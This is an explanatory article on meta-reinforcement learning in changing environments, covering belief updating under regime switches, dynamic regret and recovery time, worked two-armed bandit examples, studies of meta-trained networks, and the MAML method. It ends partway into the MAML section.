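# Meta-reinforcement learning in changing environments: how agents learn to adapt and to experiment

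## What is meta-reinforcement learning, and what does it mean for an environment to change?

Meta-reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training agents to learn new tasks quickly. An agent is any program that chooses actions and receives feedback on them, such as a robot's controller or a trading system. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on one environment until it behaves well there. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it on many related environments to produce a procedure for adapting to the next one. The idea is decades old, but most of the research dates from after 2016, according to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), republished in 2025 as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

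One reason for interest in meta-reinforcement learning is that environments can change while an agent is in use. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) mentions a shock that permanently raises market prices, a robot that is given a new job in the same building, and a racing track that heavy rain makes slippery. In such cases, engineers must often retrain a standard agent from scratch, even though much of what it learned still holds.

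### Reinforcement learning

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In a racing game, one of Hoppmann and Scholz's examples, the state includes the picture of the track and the car's speed. The actions are steering, changing speed and braking. The reward can be as simple as 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 at every other step.

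The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, and $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the process starts again. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that $P$ and $R$ depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

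A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. One run from a starting state to the horizon is an episode, and the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $\tau$ stands for the record of the episode. The discount makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing the race after 100 steps earns a return of about 0.37, and finishing after 200 steps earns about 0.13, so the agent has a reason to hurry even though the reward at the line is always 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

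Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function $f$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ from the episodes an agent has collected and returns a policy. People usually design this function by hand.

### Learning the algorithm

Meta-reinforcement learning trains $f$ itself, or parts of it, through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts quickly within one environment, using the data so far to produce adapted parameters, $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$, which fix the policy $\pi_\phi$. Depending on the method, $\phi$ may be the weights of a neural network or the contents of its memory. The outer loop slowly adjusts $\theta$, the parameters of the adaptation rule.

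Each environment in this scheme is called a task, and tasks are drawn from a task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in dynamics, rewards or starting states. For example, they might be racing tracks that differ in how slippery they are. Each round of the outer loop samples a track, lets the inner loop adapt to it over several episodes, measures the returns, and changes $\theta$ so that the same adaptation would have produced higher returns. The whole period of adaptation to one track is called a trial.

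In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Beck and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_H \mid m, \theta}\big[\, G(\tau_{K+1}) + \dots + G(\tau_H) \,\big],$$

where $m$ is a task from the task distribution and $\tau_k$ is the record of the $k$-th episode in it. Read from the inside out, this is the sum of the returns in a trial of $H$ episodes, leaving out the first $K$, averaged over the chance events within the trial and then over the tasks. The $K$ episodes are free: the agent may use them to find out about the task, and poor rewards during them cost nothing. With $K = 2$ and $H = 5$, a racing agent has two practice laps and three that count. With $K = 0$, every lap counts from the first corner.

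The choice of $K$ depends on the application and affects what the agent learns to do. Free episodes encourage bolder exploration, meaning actions taken partly for the information they yield, because a crash during these episodes does not lower the score. The crash may still do real damage, so $K = 0$ is probably the more accurate description of the problem for a robot in somebody's kitchen.

Beck and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that arrives in a home whose layout and appliances are new to it. Its makers could have trained it in a single kitchen and continued training it in the new one, but the original training would not have prepared it to learn there. Meta-training on many kitchens rewards the robot for how well it does after adapting, so it can learn, for instance, to open every cupboard on arrival. Beck and colleagues call the example aspirational because actual applications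 are more limited robotic tasks, such as walking or handling objects.

Meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training because it must produce a whole learning procedure. That procedure may also fit its training tasks so closely that it works badly on others. Meta-training makes sense when agents need to adapt often enough to justify the extra initial training.

### The hidden task and the agent's belief

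A meta-reinforcement learning agent is not told which task it is in. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent also trains on many environments, but it receives a description of the current one. It is like a driver who knows that the road is wet and only has to drive well on it. A meta-reinforcement learning agent also has to find out that the road is wet, using evidence from its own driving.

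Formally, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}^i, s_t)$, where $\mathcal{M}^i$ is the task and $s_t$ is the ordinary state within it. The agent observes $s_t$, its previous action and the previous reward, but never $\mathcal{M}^i$. An entire trial is one long episode of this process. A policy that depends only on $s_t$ is no longer enough, because two identical views of a corner may call for different speeds depending on what happened at earlier corners.

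The best policy for such a problem can depend on the complete history, or on a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision. One such summary is the ordinary state together with the belief, a probability distribution over what the current environment might be, given the evidence so far. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$b_t(m) \;\propto\; p(m) \prod_{i<t} p_m(s_{i+1}, r_i \mid s_i, a_i) ,$$

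where $p(m)$ is the probability of task $m$ before any evidence, and each factor is the probability that task $m$ would have produced what the agent saw.

Suppose the track is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the car skids at 60% of corners in the wet and 10% in the dry. One skid raises the probability of a wet track from 50% to about 86%, and a second raises it to about 97%. The agent need not do this arithmetic explicitly, since a network with memory can learn to behave as if it did. Theorists call the problem of planning over beliefs as well as states a Bayes-adaptive decision process, and solving it determines when information is worth what the agent gives up to get it.

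The formula assumes that the task doesn't change. After 20 corners in the wet, with 12 skids and 8 clean turns, the odds in favour of "wet" are about 3.3 million to one. If the track then dries, an agent using this formula needs 19 clean corners in a row before "dry" becomes more likely. This is because the formula still gives full weight to the earlier skids, which are now stale evidence, meaning experience that no longer describes the environment.

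### Three questions about a change

In a non-stationary environment, the dynamics, rewards or observations change over time. A regime is a period during which the rules stay approximately the same. These definitions are broad, so two agents that both "adapt to change" may have solved quite different problems.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, July 2026), a survey of agents that adapt without changing their weights, classifies changes by what changes, how the change unfolds, and how visible it is to the agent. The table applies the survey's main categories to the racing track.

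| Question | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Dynamics | The track becomes slippery |
| | Rewards | The organisers start to score fuel use as well as time |
| | Observations | Mud covers half of the camera |
| | Effect of actions | A faulty repair reverses the steering |
| How does it unfold? | Abruptly | A cloudburst soaks the track within one lap |
| | Gradually | The tyres wear down |
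| | Recurrently | Wet and dry spells alternate |
| | Adversarially | A saboteur waters whichever corner the agent takes fastest |
| How visible is it? | Announced | A flag signals rain |
| | Visible through experience | Only the skids reveal the rain |
| | Ambiguous | The skids fit both a wet road and worn tyres |
| | Delayed | The fuel penalty appears only in the final result |
| | Noisy | A rain sensor gives frequent false readings |

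Their full list of things that can change also includes the quality of the demonstrations an agent learns from, the instructions it receives and the time it has available. Their patterns of change also include seasonal cycles and the arrival of situations unlike any the agent has experienced.

The answers combine into a short label. An unannounced switch of rewards is "reward/abrupt/partial", and hidden dynamics that keep returning to earlier states are "dynamics/recurring/latent". Each combination requires a different ability. When a flag announces every change, a good score mostly shows that the agent can follow flags. When a change is abrupt and hidden, the agent has to detect it and quickly forget what it learned before. Under gradual drift it has to keep correcting itself, and when regimes recur it has to remember what it learned last time. An agent that considers only its last few steps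 can score very well under one-way drift and fail as soon as an old regime comes back. Run and Ding therefore want any claim about memory to be supported by at least two tests, one in which the agent should discard old experience and one in which it should recover it.

An earlier paper, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), described non-stationarity by its scope, meaning how much of the problem varies, and by its driver, meaning what causes the variation. The driver has no axis of its own here, but it matters when the change responds to the agent. Rain falls regardless of how anyone drives, whereas an opponent who is also learning will adjust to whatever the agent does. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation in a simulated sumo-wrestling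 contest, where two agents meet for repeated rounds and may both update their policies between rounds. Run and Ding leave such multi-agent cases out of their survey, which is a serious omission for markets, where other traders react.

### Variety between trials and change within them

In the standard set-up of meta-reinforcement learning, tasks differ from one another, but each stays fixed for the length of a trial. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes conventional meta-reinforcement learning as training on many decision processes whose dynamics and rewards remain constant, and reserves the term "non-stationary" for processes that evolve. *METTA* (2026) notes that tests commonly measure adaptation over several episodes of the same task or family of tasks.

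An agent can therefore do very well on a benchmark with thousands of different tracks and still be unable to adapt when rain starts on lap three, because it has only learned to identify each track from scratch, which is all the benchmark requires. Conversely, an agent may switch smoothly between two familiar regimes but fail on a track unlike either.

Run and Ding distinguish three test designs that papers often conflate. If changes fall between episodes and the agent receives a clear description of each new task, the test measures how well it follows descriptions. If the experimenter wipes the agent's memory when the task changes midway, the test measures how fast it can start again. In the third design, the agent's memory holds experience from both the old and new regimes, and only then does it have to work out which part still applies. Several popular collections of generated environments,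 including the video-game suite Procgen and the grid-world suite XLand-MiniGrid, offer enormous variety, but they test non-stationarity only if the experimenter schedules changes within the agent's lifetime.

The two-loop objective can accommodate a changing environment if each trial contains a sequence of tasks, so that the outer loop rewards adaptation to the changes as well as to the starting point. Al-Shedivat and colleagues treat a changing environment as a chain of fixed tasks, in which the probability of the next task $T_{i+1}$ depends on the current one, $T_i$. Their outer loop lets the agent gather experience in $T_i$ and then scores the adapted policy in $T_{i+1}$, which trains the agent to prepare for the coming change. They state their main assumption, which is that experience of the current task carries some information about the next. Tyre wear easily meets this assumption,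 but when a change comes without warning, the agent can respond only afterwards.

The belief needs a matching repair. If the environment can pass from regime $m$ to regime $m'$ with probability $P(m' \mid m)$, the update becomes

$$b_{t+1}(m') \;\propto\; p_{m'}(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) \sum_{m} P(m' \mid m)\, b_t(m) .$$

The sum moves some probability towards the other regimes before each new piece of evidence arrives, so the agent never becomes fully certain. If the weather on the track from the earlier example has a 5% chance of switching before each corner, the agent needs at most four clean corners to consider "dry" more likely, however many skids came before. The agent that assumed a fixed track needed 19. The drawback is that the agent is a little less confident during long stable periods. The improvement also depends on a realistic estimate of how often the weather switches, which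 a meta-trained agent has to learn from its training sequences.

### Measuring adaptation

Average return is a poor measure of how well an agent adapts, because it combines performance before, during and after a change. An agent that recovers immediately from every change but is otherwise mediocre can have the same average return as one that excels in stable periods but performs badly after each change.

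Dynamic regret compares the agent with a moving target. It is the reward lost relative to a policy that is always optimal for the current regime:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\mathrm{dyn}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V_t^{\pi_t^\star}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t) \right],$$

where $V_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ and the rules in force at time $t$, and $\pi_t^\star$ is the best policy for those rules. The index $t$ may count single steps or, as in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whole episodes. The moving target is necessary because, as the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a changing world may have no single best policy to compare with.

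Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0 for 50 pulls, and then they swap for another 50. An agent that always pulls A collects 50, so its regret against the best fixed choice is zero. Its dynamic regret is 50, because pulling the better lever each time would have collected 100. An agent that takes five pulls to notice the swap and then switches to B has a dynamic regret of 5.

With levers, the comparison is exact because a pull does not affect later pulls. In a full decision process, it is less exact because the agent may be in a good or a bad state for the new rules when they take effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a benchmark that adds up the best long-run average reward under the rules at each moment, and notes that this total generally differs from the best that anyone could actually achieve.

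How much regret is excusable depends on how much the environment moves. The variation budget adds up the movement:

$$B_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \left( \lVert P_t - P_{t-1} \rVert_\infty + \lVert R_t - R_{t-1} \rVert_\infty \right).$$

The double bars stand for the largest change at any state and action. Theorists use the budget to prove limits on dynamic regret. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), for instance, gives an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks. The basic version must be given the budget, or an upper limit on it, in advance, but an extension does not need it.

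The same paper presents it as an advantage that the budget covers both slow and sudden changes. This is also a weakness when describing an agent's ability to adapt. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) shows two payoff histories with the same budget of 3, one with changes spread over the whole period and the other with all its changes in the first third. In the lever example, the sudden swap uses a budget of 1, as does a steady drift of A from 1 to 0 and B from 0 to 1 over the 100 pulls. An agent that always pulls A has a regret of 50 in the first case and about 25 in the second.

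Recovery time looks at a single change. For a change at time $\tau$, Run and Ding average the performance over a window of $w$ steps that opens $k$ steps after the change:

$$A_k(\pi) = \frac{J_{\tau+k}(\pi) + J_{\tau+k+1}(\pi) + \dots + J_{\tau+k+w-1}(\pi)}{w},$$

where $J_t(\pi)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ at time $t$. The recovery time is the shortest delay after which the agent's average reaches a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum:

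$$T_{\mathrm{rec}} = \min\{\, k \ge 0 : A_k(\pi) \ge \alpha\, A_k(\pi^\star) \,\}.$$ The answer depends somewhat on the settings. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the agent that made five wrong pulls has a recovery time of 5 if the window is five pulls long and 4 if it is ten. The definition also presupposes positive rewards: if the best possible result is a loss of 10, reaching 90% of it would mean losing only 9, which no agent can do. A companion measure adds up the performance over a fixed number of steps after the change, and so registers the depth of the fall as well as its length.

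Measuring dynamic regret or recovery time requires knowing the optimal policy for each regime. Researchers can often compute that policy, or a good approximation, in a simulation, but not in a live market, where they have to compare agents with each other instead.

Two further measures come from work on fixed tasks, where authors often graph them without defining them. Hoppmann and Scholz define adaptation speed as the rate of improvement per training step within a new task, and sample efficiency as the improvement gained from a given amount of experience. An agent that replays one lap a thousand times may score well on sample efficiency and badly on adaptation speed. Hoppmann and Scholz also distinguish performance on new tasks drawn from the training distribution from performance on tasks outside it. The same distinction applies to changes. If an agent has trained on every degree of rain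 but never on ice, a change to ice is out of distribution.

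## Why can a learned way of adapting beat continued ordinary training?

Meta-training takes a lot of computation, and two other ways to deal with a changing environment take less. Engineers can train a single policy on data from every regime and then freeze it, or they can use tracking, which continues ordinary training on recent experience while the agent is at work. A frozen policy does well if one way of acting suits every regime, and tracking does well if the environment changes slowly. A learned way of adapting is worth the extra computation when changes are too sharp or too frequent for either method.

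### What goes wrong with frozen policies and with tracking

A simple example is a slot machine with two arms. At any moment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2, and occasionally they swap without warning. Researchers call such problems bandits, or restless bandits if the payoffs change. In the long run each arm is the better one half the time, so a frozen policy without memory earns 0.5 per pull on average, however it divides its pulls between the arms. An agent that always knew the better arm would average 0.8.

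A larger network would not help. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) similarly prove that a prediction model without memory cannot in general match the best predictor, however many functions it can represent. The loss is small when one behaviour works acceptably in every regime. For example, a driver who takes every corner slowly is safe in the wet and loses only time in the dry. The loss is large with the two arms, because the best action in one regime is the worst in the other, and averaging over regimes loses everything the agent could have gained.

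Tracking responds to change, but often too slowly. In one toy task, an agent has to find a hidden goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. Beck and colleagues note that a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn one such goal from scratch, while a meta-trained agent needs a handful of episodes. If the goal moves every 10,000 steps, the standard algorithm is still learning the old position when the goal moves to a new one. A tracking agent starts from its previous policy, which may speed up learning, or slow it down if the old habits are now wrong. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe tracking as reactive and point to walking tasks in which it could not adapt deep networks within a few updates.

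Old data are also a problem. Many algorithms use experience replay, which means they store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so after a change most of their stored data are out of date. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one partial remedy, a method that reweights stored experience to fit current conditions. It did significantly better on one task in the video game StarCraft.

Networks in reinforcement learning also often lose their ability to adapt as training goes on, according to evidence reviewed in *AltNet* (2025). The cause of this "plasticity loss" is unknown, although inactive neurons and growing weights tend to accompany it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds, through theory and tests on four benchmarks, that the problem is much smaller when change is gradual. Plasticity loss is therefore a good argument against continued training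 when changes are sudden, but a weak one when they are gradual, as with tyre wear.

Computation also limits how quickly an agent can adapt. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that after a change to a single state and action, updating the value function (the table of expected returns from every state) can take time almost proportional to the number of states. This is a worst-case result that depends on a widely accepted conjecture about computation. It suggests that no method can respond quickly to every possible change, so a fast method must use some knowledge of which changes are likely.

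### Why no fixed learning rate suits every rate of change

Any learner that tracks also has to decide how far each new observation should move its estimates. The simplest version is the Rescorla–Wagner rule from psychology,

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

where $V$ is the estimated payoff of an arm, $r$ is the latest reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose that $V$ has reached 0.8, the correct value for a good arm, and that the agent will leave the arm once $V$ drops below 0.5.

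| Learning rate | Straight losses before the agent leaves | Typical fluctuation of $V$ while the arm is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | ±0.23 |
| 0.1 | 5 | ±0.09 |
| 0.02 | 24 | ±0.04 |

The last column is the standard deviation of $V$, which equals $\sqrt{0.16\,\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. With a rate of 0.5, the agent constantly abandons good arms because of bad luck. With a rate of 0.02, it hardly ever does, but it needs 24 losses to recognize that an arm has turned bad.

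The best compromise depends on the environment. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains this with the Kalman filter, a classical method for estimating a drifting quantity from noisy readings. If $\lambda$ is the variance of the drift per step divided by the variance of the noise, the filter's learning rate settles at

$$\alpha^\star = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4\lambda} - \lambda}{2}.$$

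This is about 0.10 when $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 0.62 when $\lambda = 1$. The filter assumes that the speed of the drift is known and constant. If the speed varies, the learning rate should rise and fall with it, and any fixed value will be wrong some of the time. *Flexible learning in complex worlds* examines how much animals gain in practice from a flexible rate. A standard experiment in animal research of this kind is reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two options brings a reward and the experimenter then swaps them.

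### What a good prior does: the switching arms

The slot machine is a reversal-learning problem, and it is simple enough to work out exactly. Let the arms swap with probability 0.05 before each new pull, so that a regime lasts 20 pulls on average. Let $b$ be the agent's belief that the arm it is pulling will be the good one on the next pull. Each update has two parts. Bayes' rule first takes account of the result:

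$$b^+ = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)} \;\text{ after a win}, \qquad b^+ = \frac{0.2\,b}{0.2\,b + 0.8\,(1-b)} \;\text{ after a loss}.$$

The agent then allows for a swap:

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,b^+ + 0.05\,(1-b^+) = 0.05 + 0.9\,b^+ .$$

Starting from 0.5, successive wins raise the belief to 0.77, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.93. It then levels off at about 0.9345, however many wins follow, because each win raises it to 0.983 and the possibility of a swap brings it back down.

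Now the agent loses. The first loss gives

$$b^+ = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9345}{0.2 \times 0.9345 + 0.8 \times 0.0655} \approx 0.781, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.781 \approx 0.753,$$

and the second gives

$$b^+ = \frac{0.2 \times 0.753}{0.2 \times 0.753 + 0.8 \times 0.247} \approx 0.432, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.432 \approx 0.439 .$$

The other arm now has about a 56% chance of being the better one, so the agent switches. It has no reason to explore, because the arms are mirror images and pulling either one is equally informative.

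A learner that assumes the arms never swap uses only Bayes' rule. Each win multiplies its odds in favour of the current arm by 4, and each loss divides them by 4. With ten more wins than losses, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one.

| Straight losses | Odds if the learner assumes no change | Belief if it assumes no change | Belief if it allows for swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 | 0.93 |
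| 1 | 262,144 | 0.999996 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 0.99998 | 0.44 (switches) |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.99994 | |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.9998 | |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.9990 | |
| 6 | 256 | 0.996 | |
| 7 | 64 | 0.985 | |
| 8 | 16 | 0.94 | |
| 9 | 4 | 0.80 | |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | |

Ten straight losses only bring this learner back to even odds. Switching takes longer than that, because even the bad arm wins a fifth of the time. On average the learner needs about 18 pulls to switch, and by then the arms may well be about to swap back. The agent that allows for swaps needs about three pulls.

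The agent that allows for swaps lowers its belief by 0.18 after the first loss and by 0.31 after the second, because a single loss is probably bad luck, while two in a row start to look like a swap. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the first loss always has the larger effect.

An agent that switches readily sometimes leaves the good arm by mistake, because two losses in a row also happen there by chance, about once every 30 pulls. It usually returns after one bad pull. An agent that believes the arms swap only once in 1,000 pulls makes this mistake less often, but its belief that it has the good arm settles at 0.999, and it then needs five straight losses to switch.

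### How training supplies the prior

In this calculation, someone gave the agent the figures 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. The central argument for meta-reinforcement learning is that an agent can acquire such knowledge by training on many changing environments, without anyone specifying it. Suppose the outer loop trains a network with memory on thousands of these machines. In the training histories where two losses follow a long winning run, the same arm is still the better choice about 44% of the time. A network that switches at this point therefore earns more on average than one that stays, so training strengthens the habit of switching. The network never has to apply Bayes' rule, because its training data already contains the right proportions.

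Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, developed this idea into a general theory, in which meta-learning turns a hard problem of step-by-step inference into a regression problem. The mathematics is simplest for prediction. Let a task $\tau$, which may include a whole sequence of regimes, occur in training with probability $\psi(\tau)$, and let $\tau(x)$ be the probability that it produces the data $x$. Over all tasks, the data then have the probability

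$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x).$$

A common measure of error for a predictor $\rho$ is the log loss, $-\log \rho(x)$, which is large when the predictor gave a low probability to what happened. As Genewein and colleagues show, the average loss of $\rho$ in excess of that of $\xi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log \frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\Vert\, \rho) \ge 0,$$

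and it is zero only if $\rho = \xi$. The best possible predictor is therefore $\xi$ itself. Predicting with $\xi$ one step at a time is the same as holding a belief over tasks, with $\psi$ as the prior, and updating it by Bayes' rule. If the training tasks contain changes, the prior covers what changes and how often.

The argument describes the best possible network. A real one may fall short because it can't represent the ideal solution or because training never reaches it. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks come close.

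### Do trained networks learn such rules?

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran an early experiment with two arms whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1. The probabilities changed slowly in some episodes of 100 pulls and quickly in others. The agent was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It received its last action, the resulting reward and the step number, but not the type of episode. After training, the researchers froze its weights, so it could adapt only through its memory.

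The network had lower regret than three standard methods: UCB, Thompson sampling and the Rescorla–Wagner rule. UCB adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often, and Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best. The Rescorla–Wagner rule used a learning rate of 0.5, the best fixed rate for this mixture of episodes.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the network was adjusting its own learning rate. They fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices in blocks of ten episodes, with each block either all slow or all fast. A model with a separate learning rate for each block explained the choices better than one with a single rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the estimated rates were higher in the fast blocks. They found no such difference when they analysed a learner with a fixed rate, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the method.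 However, allowing for occasional random choices improved the fit, so the network's rule was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

None of the three competitors could estimate how volatile an episode was. Thompson sampling allowed for drift but assumed the same volatility in every episode. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learned, flexible rate can beat a fixed one, but it does not show that meta-training beats a hand-designed method that estimates volatility. It also lacks a comparison with the best achievable score. On a simpler problem with two unrelated, unchanging arms, the network beat UCB and Thompson sampling but fell short of the Gittins index, which is optimal for such problems.

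In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared recurrent networks directly with the optimum on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which optimal behaviour can be calculated. They trained ten networks on each task and found the networks' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from the optimum.

For each task, they also trained a separate network to translate between the memory states of the trained network and those of the optimal agent. Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent preserved the outputs well, but the reverse was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks store unnecessary detail. An optimal predictor of coin tosses only has to count heads and tails, whereas a network may remember heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads. A good match between memory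 states is weak evidence on its own, since even untrained networks often achieved one in the bandit tasks.

The tasks in that study stayed fixed throughout each 20-step episode. Genewein and colleagues added hidden changes. Their networks predicted sequences of zeros and ones from a source that acts like a biased coin for a while and then switches to another coin without notice. The researchers varied how the switches were distributed. In one version, a sequence switches at its midpoint with probability one half, each half then does the same at its own midpoint, and so on. Known algorithms calculate the optimal prediction exactly for this version and one other.

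The researchers trained recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of 256 symbols. Each type of network came close to the optimal algorithm in its best run, although the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on the midpoint version. Typical runs varied more, so the random starting weights made some difference. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and predicted as well as an algorithm that is given every switch point.

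When tested on sequences with a different pattern of switches, networks trained on the second of the two versions did about as badly as the exact algorithm designed for that version. Performance declined but did not collapse on sequences up to 16 times longer than those in training. These results are the clearest evidence that networks can learn when to discard outdated data, but the networks only predicted coin tosses. Unlike an agent's actions, their predictions did not affect the data they received next.

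In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) prove a guarantee for decisions. Over $T$ rounds with $J$ regimes, in which the rewards move by a total of $\Delta$, a suitably trained transformer can keep its dynamic regret within the smaller of $\sqrt{JT}$ and $\sqrt{T} + \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 5 regimes in 1,000 rounds, $\sqrt{JT}$ is about 71. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows much more slowly than this bound, and the regret of ordinary methods that assume fixed rewards can grow in proportion to $T$.

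The transformer in the proof learns by imitating MASTER, a hand-designed method that runs copies of a learning algorithm over time windows of different lengths and restarts when its tests detect a change. The proof shows that a transformer can reproduce these operations. It assumes that training finds the best-fitting weights and that a transformer can approximate the underlying learning algorithm as closely as desired, which earlier work had proved for some standard algorithms. It also requires on the order of $T^3 \log T$ training records for $T$ rounds, which is about 42 million times an unknown constant for 200 rounds. The theorem therefore establishes that transformers can forget in the right way, but not that an agent trained on rewards alone would learn to do so.

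Chen and colleagues used far less data, 100,000 training samples per setting. In the harder setting, they multiplied the rewards by a wave, so that the best action periodically became the worst. They trained the transformer on waves with cycles of 50 to 200 rounds. On a new cycle of about 56 rounds, it matched or beat MASTER and the standard algorithms. On a cycle of 40 rounds, shorter than any in training, its advantage disappeared. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the limited range of the training data.

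### The price of a learned prior

Even simple problems need a lot of meta-training. For the two unrelated arms, Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, or 2 million pulls. In the switching-arm example, the agent that allows for swaps saves about 15 pulls per swap compared with the learner that assumes no change. If training pulls count the same as real ones, it would take about 130,000 swaps to save the 2 million pulls used in training, and more if the alternative were a well-chosen fixed learning rate. Meta-training is easier to justify when many copies of an agent can share it, or when it runs in a simulator, where pulls may use almost no resources. But the simulated environment must change realistically, and for many applications nobody knows how often the real one changes.

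Theoretical work may lower estimates of how much data is required. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) studies networks that learn rules of statistical inference from simulated tasks. For models of fixed dimension, Li and Yang show that the number of training tasks need only grow polynomially with the size of each dataset, and almost linearly under stronger mathematical conditions. The data sources do not change, so the result does not yet cover an agent that has to forget.

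A learned way of adapting also depends on its training distribution. Wang and colleagues measured this by training networks on several kinds of two-armed bandit and testing each network on all of them. In some kinds, the payoff probabilities of the two arms added up to 1, so pulling one arm also gave information about the other. Networks trained on these linked arms did worse on unrelated arms than networks trained on unrelated arms did. Networks trained on unrelated arms could not exploit the link when tested on linked arms. Designers therefore cannot avoid the problem simply by making the training distribution as broad as possible, because a very broad prior gives little help on any particular task.

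A network trained only on fixed tasks may behave like the learner that needed ten straight losses to return to even odds. Run and Ding therefore warn against blaming a network's size when it fails after a switch in rewards, since it may never have trained on a case where old evidence stopped being valid.

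## How can an agent be trained so that a few weight updates are enough?

The networks in the bandit and coin-tossing experiments adapted through memory, with their weights frozen. An agent can also adapt by changing its weights, as in tracking, but tracking is often too slow. Gradient-based meta-reinforcement learning keeps the ordinary update rule and trains the starting weights so that a few updates greatly improve the agent's performance.

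### Training the starting point

Most of these methods descend from model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Let $L_i$ be the loss in task $i$, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the return. One round of the outer loop has four steps:

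1. The agent starts from shared weights $\theta$ and collects several episodes in task $i$.
2. It uses these episodes for a gradient step, which gives it weights for this task: $\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$.
3. It collects new episodes in the same task with $\phi_i$. Only these episodes count towards its score.
4. After a batch of tasks, the outer loop changes the shared weights to improve the scores: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\phi_i)$.

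The last step requires working out how the loss after the update depends on the weights before it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\phi_i) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\phi_i) .$$

The factor in large brackets comes from differentiating through the update. It contains second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the weights.

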